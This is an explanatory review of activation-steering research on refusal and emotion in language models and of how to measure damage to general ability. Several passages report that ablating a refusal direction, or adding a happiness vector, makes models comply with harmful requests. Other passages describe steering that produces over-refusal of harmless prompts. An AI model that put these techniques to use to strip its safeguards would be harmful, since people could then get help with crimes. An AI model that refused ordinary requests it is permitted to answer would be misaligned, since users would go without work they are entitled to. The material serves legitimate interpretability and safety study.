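# Steering Refusal and Emotion in Language Models, and Its Effect on General Ability

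## What is activation steering, and what does steering refusal or emotion mean?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without retraining it. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Steering edits these numbers partway through the computation and leaves the model's weights, the parameters set by training, unchanged. The edit can make the model more likely to refuse a request, for instance, or to write in an angry tone.

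Refusal and emotional expression are among the behaviours that researchers have most often tried to steer. The model also uses the same activations for arithmetic, factual recall and grammar, so an edit aimed at one behaviour can damage others. Preserving the model's general ability, meaning its performance on tasks unrelated to the steered behaviour, therefore matters as much as changing the behaviour.

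### From tokens to activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and represents each token with 1,600 numbers.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output from a rescaled copy of it and adds that output to the original. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, set out the two steps for an activation h at layer l, which in simplified notation are:

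h(mid) = h(l) + Attention(Norm(h(l)))

h(l+1) = h(mid) + MLP(Norm(h(mid)))

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and that the layers communicate through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so an edit at a single layer can change the whole output. For example, a vector that someone adds at layer 15 forms part of the input to layer 16 and every layer after that.

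### Why a behaviour might correspond to a direction

Many researchers think a behaviour like refusal follows a simple pattern in the 1,600 numbers per token. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of activations, and the further an activation extends along a concept's direction, the more of that concept it carries. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) takes this hypothesis as its starting point.

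Part of the evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the model's activations. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) trained probes on seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only the direction of each activation did almost as well as probes given the whole activation, while those given only its length, or norm, did little better than chance.

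However, a probe can find a direction that only correlates with a concept. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) found that one method of choosing directions produced a good correlate of a concept, but strengthening or suppressing it barely changed the model's behaviour. Steering is a stricter test because the experimenter changes the activation and observes how the model responds. A successful edit shows that the direction has a causal effect, at least on the kinds of prompt tried. Other directions may also be involved, and researchers disagree about whether refusal depends on more than one.

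### Finding a direction and editing along it

The usual recipe for a steering direction is the difference in means. The experimenter runs the model on a set of texts that show the behaviour and a set that do not, records the activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

d = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

For refusal, Vu and Nguyen used 416 harmful instructions, which models usually refuse, and 512 harmless ones, and recorded the activation at the last token of each instruction. Subtracting one set's activations from the other's cancels what the sets have in common, such as being instructions in English.

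Averaging does not cancel other differences between the two sets of instructions. If the harmful instructions were mostly about chemistry and the harmless ones about cooking, some chemistry would end up in the refusal direction. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, created this problem on purpose by drawing about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics. A direction made from averages then lined up closely with the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), and its score for steering the intended concepts fell by 46%. Steering with a poor direction therefore pushes the model towards the accidental topic as well as the intended behaviour, whatever the strength.

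Once there is a direction, the two standard edits are simple. Suppose that d has been rescaled to length 1. Activation addition adds a multiple of it:

h′ = h + αd

Directional ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along d. The dot product d·h measures how far h extends in that direction, so the formula is:

h′ = h − (d·h)d

As a two-dimensional example, let h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0). The first number is the amount of the behaviour, and the second stands for everything else.

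| Edit | Result | Length | Angle to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5 | 53° |
| Add 2d | (5, 4) | 6.4 | 39° |
| Subtract 2d | (1, 4) | 4.1 | 76° |
| Ablate d | (0, 4) | 4 | 90° |

Addition moves every activation by the same amount. Ablation removes an activation's component along the chosen direction, so the change depends on the activation. It would move (3, 4) and (−3, 4) in opposite directions to (0, 4), and leave (0, 4) unchanged. Ablation needs no coefficient, but it can't remove only part of the component. Both edits change the activation's length as well as its angle, which is why some researchers prefer to rotate activations instead.

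Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, describe addition as a test of whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Ablation gives evidence on whether the direction is necessary for it. They ablate the direction across the middle third of the model's layers, since a later layer could otherwise restore the removed component.

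Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few parts at a time from a large set. Each part, called a feature, has its own direction. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active, give it a label such as "apology", and then raise or lower it. Holding a feature at a chosen value is called clamping. SAEs remove the need to assemble two contrasting sets of texts for each behaviour, though Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that they are hard to train.

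### Steering strength

The coefficient α sets the steering strength. If it is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each concept is a set of tokens. As α increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens within it. So in some range of strengths, the concept is favoured and the model still has many words to choose from. Beyond that range, the probability concentrates on a few tokens. The peaks also vary between prompts, so a strength that works for one prompt may not work for another. Tests on eleven language models confirmed these predictions.

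The effect of a given α depends on the layer, because activations differ in length from layer to layer. Each layer works from a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so the size of the added vector matters only relative to the activation. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured activation lengths in GPT-2-XL and found that they grow by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly a factor of five over those 36 layers. A vector half as long as the activation at layer 5 would be only about a tenth as long as the activation at layer 41, so a coefficient that overwhelms the early layer might have little effect at the late one.

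Heimersheim and Turner tentatively suggest that the lengths grow because a layer receives only a rescaled copy, so it cannot easily cancel old information but can outweigh it by writing new information at a slightly larger scale. The growth is common but not universal, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI the lengths fell over part of the stack. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the growth and, as a practical consequence, that large coefficients hurt accuracy on a general knowledge test when the edit was made in early layers. Edits in later layers generally did better.

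Length differs between models too. According to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), it grows with model size, so the same raw coefficient in a small model and a large one amounts to two different experiments. The usual remedy is to state strength as a fraction of the activation's own length:

h′ = h + α‖h‖d

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. In the example above, ‖h‖ is 5, so α = 0.4 gives the push of 2. Xenos and colleagues scaled the push this way because a fixed push would have been negligible at some sites and overwhelming at others. They tried values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

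Even this does not make all layers alike. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes experiments on SAE features in a 2-billion-parameter model, where each coefficient was multiplied by the activation's length. That length was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24, close to the output. The same coefficients therefore made edits roughly 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. Comparing results at "the same strength" depends on knowing what the strength multiplies and which layer was edited.

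### Prompting, fine-tuning and the origin of the method

The obvious alternative to steering is a prompt such as "write this angrily", which takes almost no effort and requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Another is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by continuing training on new examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model new skills, which steering probably cannot, but it takes much more computation. Steering needs no training run, takes up no room in the prompt, and can be strengthened or weakened by small amounts. However, it requires access to the model's internals. People who can reach a model only through a company's ordinary programming interface usually cannot steer it, so most published experiments use models whose weights are public.

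A good prompt sometimes works better than steering. Xenos and colleagues compared the two on emotion, scoring each from 0 to 100 at settings that kept the text fluent and on task. Prompting beat a plain difference-in-means vector by 74 to 59 on Llama-3.1-8B and by 66 to 62 on Qwen3-8B, but the vector scored slightly higher on Gemma-2-9B, 79 to 77. Their refined direction beat prompting on the Qwen and Gemma models, scoring 80 and 89. But prompting beat every steering method on AxBench, a benchmark in which models must work assorted topics into their answers.

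Activation steering in its present form dates from 2023, though researchers had been altering activations to control text for some years, often using a separate classifier or a slow search for each vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that a single subtraction could produce a working vector. They subtracted the activations for the word "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while GPT-2-XL continued the sentence "I hate you because". The steered model wrote a declaration of love instead of an insult. At the best layer, a vector for weddings raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%, with a negligible effect on a test of factual knowledge. In October 2023, Zou and colleagues used the name "representation engineering" for a wider set of methods for reading and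 controlling such vectors, including addition and projection (the operation behind ablation). They tried these methods on honesty, power-seeking, six emotions, the recognition of harmful requests, and other concepts.

### Refusal and emotion as test cases

A model refuses when it declines to do what the user asked. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so refusal directly affects safety. A model steered away from refusal may help with a crime, while one steered towards it may turn down harmless questions, which is called over-refusal. Refusal is also easy to count. Vu and Nguyen score a response 1 if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and 0 otherwise.

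The count is crude, since a garbled answer containing an apology scores the same as a clear refusal. Some responses also fall between refusing and complying. Vu and Nguyen asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a hoax website that would cause panic, and steered it by various amounts. At one setting it refused, and at another it complied. At a setting in between, it said it would not build a real site, then described what one might look like. At a fourth setting it offered a website that teaches people to spot misinformation. They therefore also had a second model sort responses into direct answers, indirect answers, redirections and refusals. For most requests, though, the model either refuses or complies.

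Emotion has no such threshold. A story can be faintly or desperately sad, depending on word choice, rhythm and what the narrator notices. Steering emotion means changing how strongly the text expresses it. Zou and colleagues state that such experiments do not settle whether a model has or experiences emotions. To measure the effect of steering, Xenos and colleagues gave models emotionally neutral tasks, such as writing a short story about someone going grocery shopping, so that any emotion in the result would come from the steering. A second language model then rated the emotion's intensity, with 25 for faint, 50 for clearly present and 100 for unmistakable. It rated fluency and attention to the task separately, because a paragraph can sound furious whether or not it is well written.

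Studying both behaviours is useful because steering refusal tests whether an edit can flip a decision, while steering emotion tests whether it can adjust a matter of degree without changing the content. Steering emotion can also affect refusal. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness vector to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, its compliance with 500 harmful requests rose from 0% to 100%, whereas a sadness vector left it at 0%.

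## How can one tell whether a steered model has lost general ability?

A model steered too hard writes obvious gibberish, but smaller losses are harder to see. A model might write well but make more mistakes in arithmetic, or do arithmetic as well as before but become less truthful. Researchers therefore check separately whether the text is still fluent, whether the model still scores well on standard tests, and whether it has changed in ways nobody intended.

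### Fluency

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text easier to predict. At each position, the model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers can measure how well the steered model predicts ordinary human text, or how well the unsteered model predicts text that the steered model generates.

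Low perplexity does not guarantee good writing. If a model gets stuck repeating one word, the next word is easy to predict, so perplexity falls as the text becomes useless. A model that switches from English to fluent Chinese may also have low perplexity. High perplexity can be harmless, since an unsteered model may assign a low probability to a furious product review simply because it would have written a polite one.

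For this reason, *Look Before You Steer* combines several tests, discarding any output that has fewer than five tokens, repeats a token more than 15 times in a row, or has a perplexity above about 148 under the unsteered model. At one layer, about 24% of outputs failed. These rules could still miss a change of language or a loop of whole sentences. The refusal scores exclude the discarded outputs, which makes sense for studying refusal. But a user would still receive those outputs, so the share discarded is also a measure of damage.

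Human readers can judge whether a steered model's text is still comprehensible. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked 190 people to rate texts from a Llama 3 model steered towards six emotions. For most of the emotions, the texts stayed comprehensible up to a strength of about 0.15 to 0.2, then became harder to understand. Among simple text statistics, the proportion of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs followed the human ratings most closely, while average word length barely followed them.

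### Task scores

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, test whether the model can still do other work. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. GSM8K has 1,319 school-level arithmetic word problems. HumanEval has 164 problems that require short Python programs, and it runs each program to see if it works. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Tests of tool use check whether the model calls the right function with the right arguments.

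MMLU is the easiest of these for a damaged model to pass. The model usually produces only one letter, or the tester compares the probabilities of the four letters, so damage that builds up over a long answer doesn't appear. A model that has lost all its knowledge can still score about 25% by guessing. GSM8K is more demanding because the model normally writes out several steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest.

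Scoring rules can also make a model look worse than it is. A correct answer to an arithmetic problem scores zero if its format prevents the scoring program from finding it. IFEval has a strict score and a loose score, which ignores things like an introductory line or asterisks used for emphasis. *MINCE* (Das, Patwari and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for the same answers to 250 IFEval prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed every instruction in 73.2% of prompts under strict scoring and 80.8% under loose scoring. An edit that only made a model open each answer with a cheerful greeting might therefore lower its strict score by several points.

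Refusals cause a similar problem. A model steered towards refusal may decline a maths question it could have solved, and the benchmark counts the refusal as a wrong answer. Either way, the user doesn't get the correct answer, but the remedy is different, so it helps to count refusals and wrong answers separately.

### Behaviours that nobody meant to change

A steered model's behaviour can change even when its fluency and task scores hold steady. For example, the happiness vector made LLaMA-2-Chat comply with harmful requests, which a maths test would not have revealed. Testers can also check whether the model is truthful, flatters users or refuses harmless requests. No list of checks can be complete, because testers can only check for behaviours they have thought of.

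One good approach is to steer the model on cases it already handles correctly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, steered models to rely on a supplied document over what they had learned in training. They then applied the same edit to questions where the document agreed with the training and the model had already followed the document. The edit could improve little on these questions, so any change was likely to be a side effect.

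### How large a loss can a benchmark detect?

A score on a set of questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind. By luck, a particular set may be slightly too easy or too hard for it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of this sampling error, for questions marked right or wrong. If p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions:

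standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a score of 85% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 3.6 points, so the interval runs from about 78% to 92%. The table applies this formula to several tests at plausible scores.

| Test | Questions | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
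| Small subset | 100 | 85% | 3.6 points | ±7.0 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 85% | 2.8 | ±5.5 |
| Larger subset | 300 | 65% | 2.8 | ±5.4 |
| IFEval | 541 | 75% | 1.9 | ±3.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 85% | 1.0 | ±1.9 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 65% | 0.4 | ±0.8 |

A subset of 100 questions would therefore almost certainly reveal a collapse, such as a drop in accuracy from 85% to 50% caused by steering. But it could miss a loss of 3 points, which might matter a great deal to someone using the model for work.

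The formula assumes that the questions are independent. MGSM, a multilingual maths test, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems each asked in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German too. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Steering studies have one advantage, which is that they can put the same questions to the model before and after the edit. Suppose that it gets 85 of 100 right before steering and 80 after. Treated as two unrelated tests, the change is −5 points with an interval of ±10.5. Now suppose that the records show seven questions going from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. The other 91 did not change, so they add little uncertainty. The standard error then depends on the changes alone:

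standard error = √(variance of the change per question/n)

This gives −5 ± 5.8 points. The interval is much narrower, though it still includes zero. If the same pattern held on 1,000 questions, the margin would be ±1.8 and the loss would be clear. Two averages alone don't show how many answers changed in each direction, so a careful study also reports those counts.

Miller also calculates how many questions a test needs. Under one reasonable set of assumptions, it takes about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That example leaves out the randomness in the model's answers. If the model samples one answer per question and each answer is marked right or wrong, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the marks reduces this noise. On a 198-question test, going from one answer per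 question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Testing many settings can also produce false gains. A researcher who tries ten layers at four strengths tests 40 settings. Even if none of them changes the model's ability, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement. If the 40 results were independent, the chance of at least one false gain would be 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%. A reported gain in maths is therefore weak evidence that steering helped if it comes from the best of dozens of settings. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the setting on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

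### Estimating a full score from 100 questions

Running every benchmark at every setting is expensive, so many studies use small versions. Vu and Nguyen tested general ability on six sets of 100 questions from tinyBenchmarks, a collection designed to do better than a random sample of the same size. In introducing it, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, started from the records of 395 models that had already taken the full tests, and used three-quarters of them to fit a model from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university entrance exams. It gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

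P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a·θ − b)))

Here θ is a list of the test-taker's abilities, a describes which abilities the question requires, and b is its difficulty. The method groups questions with similar values of a and b into 100 clusters and keeps the most central question from each. When a new model answers these questions, each answer is weighted by the size of its cluster. The answers are also used to estimate θ, which is then used to predict how the model would do on the thousands of other questions. The final score combines this weighted score with the prediction, so it is not simply the percentage of the 100 questions answered correctly.

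On MMLU, the average error was about 2 points, and the error stayed within 4 points for all but one very weak model. Das and colleagues later tried the method on seven models and found average errors of 5.3 points on MMLU and 4.7 on GSM8K. One model's MMLU estimate was off by 17 points, and without it the MMLU average would have been about 3.3. The sample was small, and the comparison was meant to promote a rival method, but the original figure of 2 points still seems too low for models unlike those used to build the tool.

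Estimated scores may be especially inaccurate for steered models. Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly. Editing a model's activations could unintentionally cause this. If the steered model still does better on simple questions than on complicated ones, comparing scores from before and after steering may be more accurate than either score alone, because an error that raises both scores equally cancels out.

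For comparing models, the size of the subset matters more than how it is chosen. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how far apart two models must score on the full test for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten MMLU questions, the gap had to be 12.5 points for the tinyBenchmarks method and 20 for a random sample. With about 250 questions, it was 2 points or less, and random sampling did about as well as the more sophisticated methods. This standard is easier to meet than Miller's because it requires only a correct ranking and does not limit false alarms when the models are equal.

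### Testing the model as it will be used

A benchmark score is informative only if the model was steered as strongly as it would be in use. *Look Before You Steer* measured the strength at which each SAE feature raised refusals by 10 percentage points. At one layer of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 88 of 100 features reached that increase at strengths from 2 to 10, and none did at strength 1. An MMLU test at strength 1 would probably show little damage, but the model would barely have been steered.

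The same problem arises with emotion. In the ratings collected by Diallo and colleagues, fear reached its highest average, 4.8 on a scale of 0 to 7, at a steering strength of 0.35, but the text had begun to get worse at around 0.15 to 0.2. Quoting the strong emotion from one setting and the clear prose from another would be misleading. The fairest way to compare two methods is to adjust each until it changes the behaviour by the same amount, then compare their scores on other tasks.

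The ability test must also apply the edit to the same tokens as in normal use. Zhang and colleagues changed activations only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Diallo and colleagues changed them at every layer for every token the model wrote. In a 300-token solution to a maths problem, the second method changes the activations for all 300 tokens. A good score with the edit at one token is therefore weak evidence that the model would score well with the edit at every token. Some systems steer only when a detector judges the prompt harmful. If the detector never flags a maths question, steering cannot lower the maths score, so the test should measure how often the detector flags harmless prompts.

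### Counting refusals

Measurements of the intended behaviour can also be wrong. *Look Before You Steer* compared a keyword count of refusals with an independent judge on 160 outputs, 80 of which the judge considered refusals. The keyword method flagged 47 outputs, and the judge agreed on 46 of them (97.9% precision). But the method missed the other 34 refusals (57.5% recall). Most of these were soft refusals, in which the model objects, for example, that a request "perpetuates a harmful stereotype" but doesn't use a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

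Agreement with the judge also fell as steering became stronger, to 60% at strength 10 and 50% at strength 20. On a sample split evenly between refusals and other answers, 50% is no better than guessing. Many outputs at these strengths were repetitive loops that contained no refusal phrase.

These misses can make steering look more or less effective than it was, depending on its aim. Suppose a model refuses all 100 harmful requests outright, and after steering still declines 40 of them in softer words. A keyword count would show refusal falling from 100% to 0%, when it actually fell to 40%. If the aim is to increase refusal, the same fault makes steering look weaker. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Vu and Nguyen measured refusal on 104 harmful requests, and a refusal rate of 50% on that many has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points.

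A language model acting as judge can recognise soft refusals, but its verdicts also vary. Zhang and colleagues used such a judge on questions that models had previously got wrong. When they reran the models without steering, between 0% and 2.7% of the answers passed. This rerun measures how much apparent success comes from chance, and refusal studies could include one with little extra work.

### Scoring emotion

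An emotion classifier is a small model trained on texts that people have labelled with emotions. It gives each emotion a probability, which indicates how much a new text resembles the labelled examples, not how intense the emotion is. The classifier that Diallo and colleagues used was right 66% of the time on a balanced test, where guessing would have scored about 14%. Their human raters scored the intensity of each of the six emotions in a text, so they could report a mixture.

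The classifier's scores and people's ratings differed most clearly on anger. As steering towards anger increased, the classifier's score for anger rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its score for disgust rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. People's average rating for anger rose from 0.9 to 3.1 out of 7, and they also noticed more disgust and sadness. Someone relying on the classifier alone would have mistaken the anger vector for a disgust vector. The classifier's probabilities must add up to one, so a rise in one emotion lowers the others, which hides mixtures that people can see.

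Across the six emotions, the average correlation between human and classifier scores was 0.78, ranging from 0.16 for surprise to 0.99 for disgust. Each emotion's correlation uses only the average scores at eight steering strengths. A high correlation therefore means that both scores rose as steering increased, but they could still differ on many individual texts.

Human raters also disagree with one another. For every emotion except surprise, the reliability of a single rater was between 0.24 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the reliability of the average of ten raters was between 0.71 and 0.87. Surprise reached only 0.28 even with ten raters, so its scores are weak evidence of whether the steering worked.

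## Is refusal a single direction inside the model?

Much of the research on steering refusal builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They recorded the activations of 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones to get a single direction. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Removing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, with little change in most benchmark scores.

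Arditi and colleagues presented their result as an existence proof, so it does not rule out other directions. They also left open what the direction represents. The harmful instructions were both dangerous and likely to draw a refusal, so subtracting the averages cannot separate refusal from harm or danger.

*Minionese* (2026) describes two results from 2025 that complicate the idea that refusal is a single direction. Zhao and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and a different one for refusal at the tokens just after it. The harmfulness signal could persist even when the model no longer refused. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal, which they called concept cones. Each cone contains every positively weighted mixture of a few basic directions, so it holds infinitely many.

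### Directions for different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as when a user forgets to attach a file, asks a text model to draw, or asks it what it had for breakfast. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two covered requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as human, and two covered incomplete or ambiguous requests. The last covered harmless requests that only sound dangerous. The researchers computed each direction from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 that did not.

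The directions were far from identical. These are some of the cosine similarities in Gemma:

| Pair of directions | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Help with crimes, hate speech | 0.92 |
| General safety, help with crimes | 0.73 |
| Incomplete requests, ambiguous requests | 0.69 |
| Treating the model as human, incomplete requests | 0.46 |
| General safety, treating the model as human | 0.23 |
| General safety, incomplete requests | 0.13 |

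Sampling noise does not explain the gaps. When Joad and colleagues recomputed the direction for each kind of refusal using fresh prompts of that kind, the average similarity was between 0.96 and 0.99. Subject matter doesn't easily explain the gaps either, since all 11 kinds of refusal covered many subjects, including politics and law.

The source of the prompts may explain some of the difference. Two of the directions represent safety in general but come from different datasets, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot, and their similarity is only 0.66. The CoCoNot safety direction has a similarity of 0.72 with the direction for CoCoNot's ambiguous requests, compared with 0.31 for the WildGuardMix safety direction. The datasets word their prompts differently, and the directions probably reflect some of that wording.

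Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled the wording more tightly. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, and the prompts in each set shared a topic and had nearly the same form. In a set about finding a phone number, for example, one prompt might name a fictional person, so the model should say it doesn't know, and another might name a real private individual, so it should refuse for privacy reasons. The other two prompts were matching versions that the model could properly answer. Across six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the similarity between the "don't know" direction and the safety direction was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest.

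This similarity determines how much the two directions share. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine similarity c, the part of each that lies along the line midway between them has length:

shared part = √((1 + c)/2)

For cosine similarities of 0.70 and 0.79, the shared part has a length of 0.92 and 0.95, the range that Son and colleagues report. The part unique to each direction has a length of 0.32 to 0.39. The shared part is therefore large, but these lengths follow from the cosine similarity, so they aren't separate evidence that the directions are similar.

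A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also recognised "don't know" refusals, with an accuracy of 80% to 86%. But one trained on "don't know" refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Safety prompts seem to better reveal what the two kinds of refusal have in common.

Averages can mislead even within a single kind of refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that in Qwen3-1.7B, a plain difference in means for "I don't know" answers also picked up the topic and how current it was. A trained probe mainly picked out the opening words of such answers.

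The refusal direction can also differ between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compared the English refusal direction with those for other languages at layer 30. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, but the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it, with a similarity of about −0.01. The Bashkir refusal signal peaked later, at around layers 35 to 40, so a researcher who looked at only layer 30 could have concluded that Bashkir had none.

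### Similar refusal rates, different wording

Different directions can have similar effects. Joad and colleagues steered each model along each of the 11 directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each set. At the strongest setting, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used.

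That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because differences between the directions can't show when the model refuses nearly everything. At moderate strengths, the directions did differ. Those for safety and policy raised refusals quickly, while those for missing abilities and unclear requests needed stronger steering.

A fairer comparison uses a different strength for each direction, so that both produce similar refusal rates on harmful prompts. At strength 30, the direction for help with crimes led the model to refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for treating the model as human needed strength 60 to reach 100% and 66%. Over-refusal was therefore about the same, although each 66% figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. At weaker strengths, over-refusal fell well below the unsteered model's 50%, which is strange for steering towards refusal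 and makes those figures harder to trust.

In Gemma, adding any one of the 11 directions could produce refusals, but removing any one of them left at least 85% of refusals in place on a mixed set of prompts. Removing a direction drawn from a mixture of all the kinds of refusal had a much broader effect, so the kinds seem to share a component.

The choice of direction affected the wording of refusals more than their number. A language model sorted 25 steered refusals per direction by the reason given. When Gemma was steered along the treating-as-human direction, every refusal cited the limits of an AI. Along the incomplete-request direction, 76% gave an unclear request as the reason. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied that it did not understand. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the treating-as-human direction most often led to ordinary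 safety refusals.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, examined this difference in wording in Gemma-2-9B. They looked for one direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary questions and another that separates questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", from the same ordinary questions. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees.

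They then raised the 250 SAE features most associated with each direction while the model answered 50 harmless questions. The harm-related features caused 8 refusals and the self-related features caused 7, while random features caused none in 150 trials. With samples this small, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29% for the harm-related features and from 7% to 26% for the self-related ones. The results therefore show that both sets can cause refusals, but not which has the stronger effect. The model also gave different reasons for refusing. With the harm-related features raised, it said learning Spanish was potentially dangerous, and with the self-related features raised, it said that, as a language model, it couldn't learn a language.

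In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added a harm direction while the model responded to ten questions about itself that it was already refusing. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its wording changed. Words and phrases associated with safety refusals, such as "harmful" and "illegal", rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same size. Adding the self-related direction to harmful requests had a much smaller effect, raising phrases like "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

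These results support the idea that refusal has separable parts. The evidence is weaker for the paper's further suggestion that the direction of Arditi and colleagues is a mixture of such parts. The harm direction had a similarity of only 0.68 with a difference-in-means direction from the same prompts. But there were only ten prompts of each kind, and each activation has 3,584 numbers, so many directions would separate the two groups perfectly. Two methods could easily produce different directions even if refusal had a single cause.

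### How many dimensions does refusal need?

If refusal has several parts, an edit along one direction might miss some of them. Wang and colleagues tested this by steering with sets of one, two, three or five directions. Addition with k directions becomes:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Ablating a set of directions removes everything in the space they span, which is a plane for two directions. A behaviour counts as t-dimensional if, for both addition and ablation, control improves until the set has t directions and then levels off. An edit succeeds only if it changes the behaviour and leaves the response coherent.

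They studied two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with 50 test prompts per setting and three answers to each. One was the refusal of harmful requests. In the other, which they call refusal in general contexts, the model was instructed to refuse everything, so it declined even to compare nuclear fission with fusion.

For harmful requests, one direction gave nearly as much control as five, in line with the 2024 result. More than one way of calculating the direction worked, which suggests that no particular direction is special. For refusal in general contexts, even five directions were not enough. In Llama, one method levelled off at about three directions, but ablation remained ineffective. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals, but removing three or more directions made the responses less coherent.

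This contrast calls for caution for two reasons. First, the directions for safety refusal came from prompts, at the point where the model is about to answer, while those for general refusal came from the last token of complete questions and answers. Five directions may have failed because that token is a poor place to find what makes a model start refusing. Second, a model that refuses because the user told it to is following an instruction. The directions may have missed whatever lets it follow instructions in general, in which case the result is weaker evidence about refusal itself.

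### Which parts of the network carry the effect?

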